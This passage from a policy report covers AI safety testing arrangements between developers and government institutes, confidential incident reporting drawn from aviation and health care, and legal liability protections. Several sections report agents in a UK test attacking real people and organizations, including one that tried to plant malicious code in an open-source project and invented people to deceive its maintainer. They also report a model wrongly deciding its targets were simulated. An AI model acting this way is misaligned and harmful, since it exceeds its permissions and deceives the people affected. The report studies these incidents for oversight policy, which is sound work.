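| Hidden reasoning | Why a model or a safety monitor acted as it did | OpenAI let UK AISI read its monitors' reasoning; UK AISI has also analyzed Mythos 5's reasoning |
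| Weights | How the model works inside, without relying on the developer | No example in either company's account |

Anthropic gave the institutes a range of model versions, from one with no safeguards to one with all of them. Testers could work out an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defenses. They could also see how Anthropic's classifiers scored each attempt, so they knew whether they were getting closer to a successful attack. OpenAI switched off some of its protections for UK AISI. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that testers would not lose access halfway through.

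OpenAI pointed out that UK AISI, with deep access, discovered some failures that would be much harder for an outsider to find. Such access is therefore a good way to find weaknesses quickly, but the number found is a poor guide to how easily a criminal could exploit them.

OpenAI has given UK AISI only limited access to its models' hidden chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It let UK AISI read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations for misuse, but did not list that of ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5 among the things it had shared.

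A later British study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), shows why testers want this kind of material. It examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attacked real people during a test. The researchers recreated the test and analyzed both the model's actions and its reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation, which the researchers could not have learned from its actions alone. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

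Neither company listed model weights or training details among the things it shared. An institute can run most of its tests while the model stays on the developer's computers, which avoids much of the risk of theft. This may be why developers have been willing to give institutes access to versions without safeguards. Testing on classified networks could be harder to arrange this way, because governments usually keep those networks separate from the internet. The developer might have to install a copy of the model on them.

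CAISI can examine some Chinese models without asking permission or offering their developers anything in return, because the developers publish the weights. It has evaluated several, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But it depends on the goodwill of leading American companies for comparable access to their models.

### What the agreements leave open

The companies and CAISI have said little about the terms of their agreements. When Haven examined the American arrangements in September 2024, the full texts were not public. The official announcement did not set out what would happen if a company ignored a test result, or which findings would be serious enough to require action.

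In the May 2026 announcement, NIST also did not specify how long before a launch a developer must hand over a model, or whether that version must match the one it releases. If testers get a model three days before its launch and find a serious flaw, the developer will have little time to fix it. A test of an early version may also miss abilities that appear after further training. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the new agreements without giving a reason, according to Transformer.

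Developers would also want to know who sees the results. NIST stated that evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, and that they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. A developer that lends a model to CAISI should expect other agencies to learn about the model's weaknesses. NIST's 2024 and 2026 announcements contain no promise that those agencies will not use a finding against the company. The announcements also do not mention incident reports, so a developer could honor its agreement with CAISI without reporting a break-in by one of its agents.

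Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, as Transformer noted. This makes sharing less risky for developers, because a bad result does not automatically block a release, but it also makes the result less useful to the public. CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos shortly before the government restricted access to it in 2026, yet CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence on that decision. Developers might reasonably conclude that a good test result would do little to protect them from a decision made elsewhere in the government.

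### The dispute over British access

The agreements also rely on an institute's ability to keep a borrowed model under control. UK AISI failed to do this in July 2026. When it tests models' hacking ability, it deliberately gives them access to the open internet and switches off some safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute then discovered that some of the agents in the test had taken sustained action against real people and organizations.

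The institute counted 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic attributed the episode to failures in security controls and in the model's behavior. It paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its monitoring.

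The episode made lending models to governments riskier for developers, because a company that removes a model's safeguards at a government's request may share the blame if the government's containment fails. It also had an unexpected benefit for governments. UK AISI found the incident in its own systems, published an account of it and later studied the cause, so the public learned things about Mythos 5 that it might not have learned if the incident had happened inside a company.

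Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1, the next model in the series, before releasing it in September. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). The UK government's Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

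Part of the explanation emerged two weeks later. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico broke the story on 24 September and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

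The request fits what Anthropic wrote when it released Mythos 5.1. The company limited the model to a group of American organizations and said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including foreign ones. But Anthropic had also limited the earlier Mythos 5 to selected American organizations, and UK AISI could still test that model, as Ticong observed. The accident in July may have made Anthropic more cautious, although neither side has given that as a reason.

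*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also applied to three models the companies launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Officially, the request was only for a delay, but a delay can defeat the purpose of pre-deployment evaluation. If a company releases a model as soon as the American tests end, British testers get it at the same time as everyone else.

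The White House may have quickly reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that it had, and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cites only the Telegraph for this news. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

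Even if the reversal holds, the episode shows how easily another government's influence can outweigh an offer of technical help. Judging by the published record, UK AISI had given Anthropic and OpenAI some of the most useful outside testing they had received. Anthropic still appears to have gone along with the White House, which can help or hurt its business far more than UK AISI can. The United States also had something to lose, because American officials had planned from the start to prepare their feedback with the British, and the two institutes had jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as recently as July 2026.

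### CAISI's independence

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented a new executive order on AI. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later made the request about British testing. The instruction came amid worries that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

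Members of both parties objected. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross on 26 June asking him to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers. In August Khanna (2026), a senior House Democrat, asked the commerce secretary to justify the decision.

The center still published some work. NIST lists several later publications, including assessments of Chinese models and guidance on preparing for incidents. The assessments of Chinese models may have become less complete, however. Khanna's letter complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in those models, although the AI Action Plan had directed it to study them. The most recent evaluation of an American company's model on NIST's list is the o1 test from December 2024. CAISI had therefore published little about American models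 for a year and a half before the order, so the public lost less information than the headlines suggested.

Keeping test results secret has mixed effects on developers' willingness to share. If CAISI will not publish its results, a company has less to fear from a worrying result but loses the credible endorsement of a good one. Outsiders also cannot check whether the company fixed the flaws that the tests found.

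Leadership changes have probably hurt the exchange too. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily. Before handing over a model without safeguards, a developer will want to know who will be responsible for it. The developer may also worry that officials who dislike it will use the results unfairly.

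The White House has meanwhile taken more control of the center. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to help manage CAISI, Reuters reported in October, citing The Information. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official blamed the move on problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and argued that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

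ABC News reports that critics fear the White House could soften or suppress CAISI's findings to please the AI industry, while others hope that a closer connection to the president will bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen. A more influential CAISI could give developers better help, but its findings would also reach people who could delay a product. A developer with a dangerous model might then be more careful about which models it shares.

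Developers could also lose the feedback that makes lending a model worthwhile. The executive order of June 2026 set up a separate, classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and Budd noted that it lets the director of the NSA decide when to share those assessments with developers. If the NSA keeps a finding secret, the developer will have lent its model without learning what to fix.

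## Confidential reporting: lessons from aviation and health care

An AI developer would worry less about sharing bad news if the recipient could not punish it or pass the news to anyone who could. American aviation has relied on such a recipient since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, pays for the program but usually doesn't learn who wrote the reports.

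The program grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

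### How a pilot's report travels

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, flies too low and sends NASA a written report of what happened. A strip on the report form has the pilot's name and contact details so that an analyst can call with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot as proof of reporting, keeping no record of who sent the report. Analysts also delete anything else in the text that could identify the pilot or the other people involved.

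The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which sets out the current rules, bars the agency from using such a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. If the agency hears about the low flight from someone else, such as an air traffic controller, it can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their license if the violation was inadvertent and did not reveal a lack of competence, the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years, and the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation or of the date when they should have become aware of it.

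Reports of crimes and accidents get no protection. NASA checks for both before it removes any names. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department, reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, and both to the FAA. A pilot who deliberately broke a rule without committing a crime can still be penalized, but the FAA can't use the report as evidence.

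Filing a report takes an honest pilot about half an hour. The report cannot make a penalty more likely, and it removes the penalty if somebody else noticed the mistake. In the earlier model, NASA's confidentiality leaves the pilot with almost nothing to lose by disclosing, and the FAA's waiver provides the relief.

### Why the regulator gave the program away

The FAA first tried to run the program itself, in 1975. It offered to waive discipline, but most aviation organizations opposed the program because they believed the agency had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA then brought in NASA as an "honest broker" (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). To win the organizations over, the FAA also agreed to keep the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft out of the database. Reports rose about tenfold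 when NASA took over.

An older FAA program had failed for a different reason. From 1968 to 1971 the agency collected reports of near collisions, at first granting immunity to the people who sent them. It withdrew the immunity after about a year, and then received so few reports that it ended the program. These failures suggest that people want both relief from penalties and a recipient they trust. The effects of the two are hard to separate, because pilots distrusted the FAA throughout and several things changed at once in 1976.

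At first, a single report protected everyone involved in an incident from FAA enforcement, including people who had not reported anything. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to end this immunity in 1979. He complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. In 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and the immunity had blocked another 116. Industry groups replied that only about 3% of reports related to enforcement. A congressman found that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within 45 days, as Eisenbraun recounts.

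The two sides compromised, and since 1979 the waiver has covered only the person who reports, and only if they have no recent violation. The program still grew from roughly 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s to more than 10,000 in a typical month today, so the broader immunity was probably not essential. A government designing a similar program for AI could reasonably start with the narrower waiver.

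### Reports that the company and the regulator read together

Many airline employees now report to their employer first. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), reports go to a committee with one representative each from the airline's management, the employees' union and the FAA. The committee investigates the event and tries to agree on a remedy, such as extra training. Each member must be able to accept the outcome, even if they don't like it. If the members cannot agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides whether to accept the report.

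The regulator takes part in this program and often knows who made the mistake. The program protects employees by limiting what the regulator and the airline may do with the information. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the agency takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts. The airline cannot use the report to discipline the employee, though it may act on what it learns independently. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsehood, recklessness or intentional violations. If the committee rejects a report for recklessness alone, the FAA may open an investigation using basic facts such as the date and flight number, but it has to find its own evidence.

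The program waives any deadline for a report that is the FAA's only source of information about an event. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's argument that relief should be larger when the authority was unlikely to find out on its own.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) also found weaknesses in the arrangement. The audit began with a 2006 accident in El Paso that killed a mechanic. A committee accepted the pilots' report into the program, although investigators were bound to learn about a death anyway. The FAA's representative on that committee had previously flown for the same airline. The program covered 73 airlines, but each kept its own data, and the summaries sent to FAA headquarters mostly gave the number of reports rather than their content. The auditors could not see the airlines'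 data either.

Trust was also easily lost. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways pulled out of reporting programs in disputes over how the airlines treated people who reported, and Delta's pilots stayed out from December 2006 to January 2009. Some pilots saw even compulsory retraining as punishment.

### Whether flying became safer

Individual reports have led to safety fixes. One night in the 1970s, air traffic control cleared a pilot near Las Vegas to descend to 3,500 feet in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report to NASA was the second of its kind. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures there. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an account of the program's first quarter, counted 1,464 reports and 130 bulletins about possible hazards. The FAA and others responded to 108 of the bulletins. NASA also says the reports considerably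 influenced the Sterile Cockpit Rule of 1981, which restricts distractions for pilots at critical stages of a flight.

Nobody knows how many crashes these changes prevented, and NASA calls the number "unknowable". The available evidence is mostly report counts, which are ambiguous because a rise can mean more candor or more failures. NASA took the record of more than 100,000 reports in 2023 as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. A fall can also look like good news. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs an ASAP for smaller operators, saw monthly reports drop from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that its members may have been flying more safely, but may also have been reporting less.

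The number of reports can also change for reasons unrelated to safety or candor. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates that ASRS could receive up to 126,000 reports a year, 107,100 of them forwarded by airlines from their own reporting systems. Much of the growth since the 1970s may therefore come from electronic forwarding. NASA also warns that the several thousand altitude errors reported to it each year could be more than half of all such errors or only a small fraction.

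Measurements that do not depend on people's willingness to report can help settle such questions. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, investigators compared incident reports with position data. Reporting systems, some of them mandatory, contained a little more than 18 close calls a year between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The army's systems contained no near misses from the area. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the NTSB that position data showed 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet, or about 67 a year. The definitions differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much went unreported.

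Still, the reports had described the right dangers, including helicopters flying above their recommended altitudes. The FAA had the data but did not analyze it sufficiently or act in time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. An inducement can succeed in getting people to share information without preventing any harm if the recipient lacks the staff or the will to use the information.

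### A legal privilege for hospitals

Hospitals, unlike pilots, fear that their own analysis of how a patient was harmed could become the best evidence against them in court. Congress addressed this in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 with an evidentiary privilege, a rule that keeps a document from being demanded or used as evidence. The privilege covers analysis that a hospital sends to a patient safety organization, which collects such material from many hospitals and advises them. CHPSO, one such organization in California, says hospitals can then discuss safety events "without fear of discovery or subpoena". Patients can still sue, and the privilege does not cover the ordinary medical record.

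State courts have narrowed the protection. The Kentucky Supreme Court held in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) that a hospital could not use the privilege to withhold an incident report that state rules required it to make. The Florida Supreme Court took a similar view in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of medical errors. Similarly, if one law requires an AI developer to keep a record of an incident, sending a copy to a confidential body under another law may not keep that record out of court.

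*Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with such an organization and that nearly all of those found it valuable. Four in five said its feedback had helped prevent harm. CHPSO alone received 375,472 reports in 2019, about three times as many as ASRS expects in a year.

These figures are opinions and counts, though, and do not show that fewer patients were harmed. A later review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, *The PSO Program*, examined barriers to nationwide progress and noted that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients had experienced harm. The office also reported in July 2025 that hospitals had failed to capture half of the harm events it examined. Hospitals may have improved, since the office's 2012 review found that their reporting systems missed most harm, but the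 privilege cannot help with an event that nobody at the hospital recorded. A developer with billions of agent runs to search has much the same difficulty catching incidents.

### A confidential channel for AI near misses

Several proposals would bring this kind of reporting to AI. Kolt and colleagues propose a scheme that covers near misses as well as actual harm. Gailmard and colleagues would require reports of a narrow class of severe events and make reporting voluntary for less serious ones, which would keep costs down and build trust. Bommasani and colleagues add that existing regulators could handle many of the problems reported, so a government might not need new powers over AI before it starts collecting reports.

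The proposals differ from ASRS in who would receive the reports. Kolt and colleagues want the government recipients to be independent and technically competent, but also to have legal authority to respond. They mention the Federal Trade Commission, among other agencies, which takes companies to court. NASA won pilots' trust largely because it had no such authority. A government could instead give the reports to a body without enforcement powers, which could send regulators general lessons and urgent warnings.

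Copying ASRS, aviation's reporting system, would not protect AI developers from much of what they fear. The FAA can offer pilots relief from penalties because it can take away their licenses. Nobody licenses AI engineers, and a waiver of regulatory penalties would not protect a company from a victim's lawsuit or a newspaper story.

The likely reporters also differ. ASRS reports come from individuals, who often know by the end of a flight that they made a mistake. An AI near miss may go unnoticed in the company's logs until a team investigates, and by then the company's lawyers are likely to have a say in what happens next. An engineer could report alone, but that would be closer to whistleblowing. The railroad version of ASRS may be a better model because each participating railroad signs an agreement with the regulator, and employees who report to NASA are protected from discipline by their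 employer as well as from fines.

Airlines have an unusually strong common interest in safety, since a crash can make passengers nervous about flying with any of them. AI developers also have some common interest in safety, because a disaster could bring restrictions on the whole industry. But a developer can also win customers from a rival whose model has misbehaved.

Under exclusions like those of ASRS, the recipient would probably have treated the Medicare breach as an accident or a possible crime and forwarded the report with OpenAI's name on it. OpenAI would also have missed the 10-day deadline, because it took four weeks to write to Services Australia after documenting the breach. The agent's failed attempt on the health institute might have qualified, unless officials considered the attempt itself a crime. Such a channel would therefore mostly bring in near misses, and a government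 would need another way to learn about the worst incidents.

### Too few companies to hide among

Removing names protects a pilot because there are so many pilots. NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots in February 2026. If there were five frontier developers, a random guess at which one had filed an anonymous report would have a one-in-five chance of being right, and the details in the report would improve those odds. Perhaps only two of the five had a model that could do what the report describes, and only one was testing it that month. The recipient could delete those details, but other developers need many of them to check whether their own models have the same fault.

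Opening the reporting system to more companies would help a little, because thousands of businesses use AI agents and their reports of ordinary failures would make a developer's report harder to identify. But a report of a failure that only the most advanced models could produce would still stand out.

The best reply to the objection is that confidential reporting does not have to be anonymous. An FAA inspector on an ASAP committee often knows who made a mistake, and a patient safety organization knows which hospital it is advising. In an AI program, the recipient could likewise know which developer had reported. The law would bar regulators and courts from using the report against the developer, but they could still investigate with evidence from elsewhere. For most reports, the recipient could wait until several developers had described similar problems and then publish the lessons together.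 It would pass on urgent warnings immediately, without naming the developer, as NASA does with time-critical hazards.

This reply is convincing for fines and lawsuits, but less so for publicity. A rule about evidence does not stop journalists or rivals from guessing which company a warning came from. Public-records requests could also reveal the company's identity. NASA protects the identities of people who file reports partly through an exemption for personal privacy, which companies can't use. An exemption for trade secrets might not cover an embarrassing mistake, so Congress would probably have to write an exemption specifically for these reports.

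Money should not be a great obstacle. Processing the aviation reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each at the expected volume. There would be far fewer AI reports, but interpreting them would require specialists who cost more. A small program would be more vulnerable to a dispute, however. When American's pilots pulled out of their program, the FAA still had dozens of other airlines to learn from. If one of five frontier developers left, the government would lose reports from a fifth of the industry's leading companies.

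## Protection from lawsuits for sharing information

A confidential channel can keep a developer's name out of the newspapers, but it does not stop the victim of an incident from suing. Legislators can protect developers from lawsuits, and companies have repeatedly asked for this. The phrase "liability protection" covers several different rules, and a developer that gets only one of them could still face most of the consequences it kept quiet to avoid.

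If an AI agent damages a hospital's computers, four kinds of legal protection could affect whether its developer reports the incident to the government.

| Protection | Cost it removes | What the developer still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for the act of sharing | Lawsuits over the report itself, for example because it contained a customer's private data | The hospital's lawsuit over the damage |
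| Immunity for the underlying harm | The hospital's lawsuit | Bad publicity and possibly fines or criminal charges |
| Evidentiary privilege | The hospital's use of the report as evidence | A lawsuit that relies on other evidence, such as the agent's logs |
| Exemption from public-records and antitrust law | Release of the report to journalists or rivals, and claims that developers who exchange reports are colluding | The hospital's lawsuit, and leaks |

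In the earlier worked example, disclosure cost the company 40, the government's help was worth 5, and concealment cost 20 on average. Suppose lawsuits over the harm make up 20 of the 40, and lawsuits over the act of sharing make up only 3. Immunity for sharing cuts the net cost of reporting from 35 to 32, which is still more than 20, so the company conceals the problem. If the company instead has immunity for the harm, the net cost falls from 35 to 15, and it reports.

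This works only if a company loses the immunity when it conceals the harm. Suppose lawsuits also account for 60 of the 100 that the company loses when a concealed problem comes out. If the law protects the company whether or not it reports, it loses only 8 on average by concealing the problem. The company then keeps quiet, even though reporting now costs it less. It also has less reason to be careful, because removing a 10% chance of the problem is now worth 0.8 to it instead of 2.

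A privilege would probably be the most useful of the four protections for a bad evaluation result, which has no victim yet. Legal protection does less for model internals, although an exemption from public-records law stops rivals from using public-records requests to learn how a developer trained its model.

Safe harbors for outside researchers protect people who test a model without the developer's permission, but they don't give the developer a new reason to share safety information.

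### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the best American test of whether legal protection gets companies to share information. Congress passed it when the government did not know the extent of the threats to American computer networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Legislators hoped that companies would share more of what they saw if doing so carried less legal risk.

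The law covers "cyber threat indicators", which are technical signs of an attack such as a malicious website or a new hacking technique, and measures for defending against attacks. If a company follows the law's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against it for sharing or receiving an indicator.

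The U.S. Code also requires governments to withhold shared indicators when people request them under public-records laws, and it lets companies exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law. Agencies may not use an indicator to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, although they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. A company that shows a privileged document to an outsider can lose the right to keep it out of court, but under the Act, sharing an indicator with the federal government does not forfeit any privilege the company already had.

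The Act does not create a new privilege, however, or give immunity for the underlying harm. If hackers steal patients' records from a hospital with poor security, the patients can still sue the hospital over its security, but not for telling the government how the hackers got in.

The Act is a fairly easy test of legal protection because a company that shares a hacker's web address is mostly describing what somebody else did, while a developer that reports an AI incident is describing a failure of its own product. If legal protection did not get companies to share much information about hackers, similar protection would probably get developers to share even less about AI incidents.

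### How much companies shared

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) program in 2016 to collect and distribute indicators under the Act. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials as the Act (CISA), runs the program. Participants connect their security equipment to a government server, which automatically sends indicators to everyone in the program. Joining is free, and companies choose whether to contribute indicators.

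*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (DHS OIG, 2025) gives annual totals, which include defensive measures.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
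| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators shared through AIS fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Most of the drop came from one federal agency, which left the program after sharing about 9 million indicators. The agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. A federal agency is unlikely to stop sharing information with another one because it fears lawsuits.

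The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on poor recruitment. The cybersecurity agency had no strategy for attracting or keeping contributors, and in May 2022 it paused its outreach without explanation. At least one major organization learned about AIS only through its own research. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that managers dropped a planned outreach guide, partly because the agency had inaccurate information about its participants. But the number of participants had already halved by 2021, so the pause cannot explain most of the decline.

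One participant also accounted for most of the recovery in 2024. A private cybersecurity platform joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. The other participants contributed roughly 550,000 indicators to that collection, only slightly more than the 2023 total of 514,000.

The Act's legal protections were in force throughout these years, while the volume of sharing rose and fell more than tenfold. Legal protection may have been necessary for some companies, but it was clearly not enough to keep them in the program. Officials told the inspector general about other obstacles, including a lack of money and staff, software that did not work well with the system, and trouble identifying the indicators relevant to a particular industry. The inspector general approached 135 private participants, and the ten who gave their views found the program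 useful, but people who had stopped using it were probably less likely to answer.

The Act also makes it easy for companies to benefit from shared information without contributing any. According to the U.S. Code, it does not let agencies withhold shared indicators from companies that supply none, or make federal contracts depend on sharing. These limits keep the program voluntary, but they rule out an exchange in which a developer sees its rivals' reports only if it submits its own.

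AIS figures do not measure everything the Act achieved. Companies receive the same protection when they share indicators with one another or through industry groups. The Act may have had more effect on this kind of sharing, because companies know the recipients.

### What happened when the protection lapsed

Congress had limited the Act to ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025, during a fight over government funding. The lapse was a chance to see whether companies would keep sharing without it. Companies could still share information, and the law still protected anything they had shared before the deadline, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) told its clients. Information shared after the deadline no longer had the Act's special protection.

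Some companies became more cautious. Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Exposes Companies to Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* reported that the lapse was forcing executives to reassess what they shared. Congress revived the Act on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed an extension on 3 February, which runs to the end of September and retroactively covers the earlier gap (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026).

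A year after the first lapse, Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat intelligence, said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act, so he had little reason to play down the damage. Still, this is one person's impression, and the first lapse lasted only six weeks. Companies that already had agreements and trusted contacts may have kept sharing out of habit, or because they expected Congress to act. Cuts to the federal cybersecurity workforce also reduced the number of government alerts, which makes it harder to compare sharing before and after the lapse.

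Short extensions make it hard for a company's lawyers to build a sharing program around the protection, because it may vanish in a few months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that the latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defense bill. The House version of the bill contained one and the Senate version did not, according to Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee. He wants new limits on the government's contacts with social media companies in return for his support, and neither side is arguing about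 whether the legal protections work.

The Act is also an awkward fit for AI, which its text does not specifically address. Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would add others, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The Act probably already protects a developer that reports hackers misusing its model. It is less clear whether it would protect a report about a model that broke into a website on its own, or about a test showing that a model could help build a weapon.

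President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI security threats. CAISI and the national cyber director's office would help run it. But a presidential plan cannot create immunity from lawsuits, so a developer that used the center would still depend on the 2015 Act or a new law for protection.

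### Immunity in return for publishing documents

Several proposals for AI go further than the 2015 Act by offering immunity for the harm itself. In June 2025 Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors by AI products that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use to serve their clients. If a doctor followed an AI product's advice and gave a patient the wrong dose, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer.

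The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would require a developer seeking this protection to publish two documents before releasing its product. A model card would describe the sources of the training data, the tests, the results and the product's limitations. A model specification would contain the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including those hidden from users, any guiding document from its training, and the guidance for people who rated its answers. The developer could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about known ways the product fails.

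The bill would therefore lead developers to disclose evaluation results and a few details of how they train their models, but not the weights. It has no specific provision for incident reports. The nearest equivalent is a 30-day deadline for updating the documents after a developer discovers a "new and material failure mode". A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity only for later harm caused by the missing update. The bill would not protect reckless or willful misconduct.

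Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, advised Lummis's office on the draft and tentatively endorsed the bill. According to VentureBeat (2025), he had three reservations: a company could accept the risk of lawsuits and keep its specification secret, thirty days could be too long to wait in a crisis, and companies might redact too much in the name of intellectual property.

The bill's most serious weakness is probably that developers can stay out, because a developer with something very damaging to hide has the most reason to do so. The bill also offers little to a developer mainly worried about an incident like the Medicare breach, because no professional was using OpenAI's agent to serve a client and the company had not released it. Lummis argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that her bill would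 not create blanket immunity, and the limits in its text support her. The bill attracted little interest in Congress. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors and no action after the day she introduced it.

An early version of California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given AI developers a defense against lawsuits for injuries and property damage if a private organization approved by the state attorney general had certified their models. A certifier could have demanded test results that a developer would never publish. But developers would have chosen their own certifiers, so certifiers might have competed for customers by asking for less. The bill did not become law in 2025.

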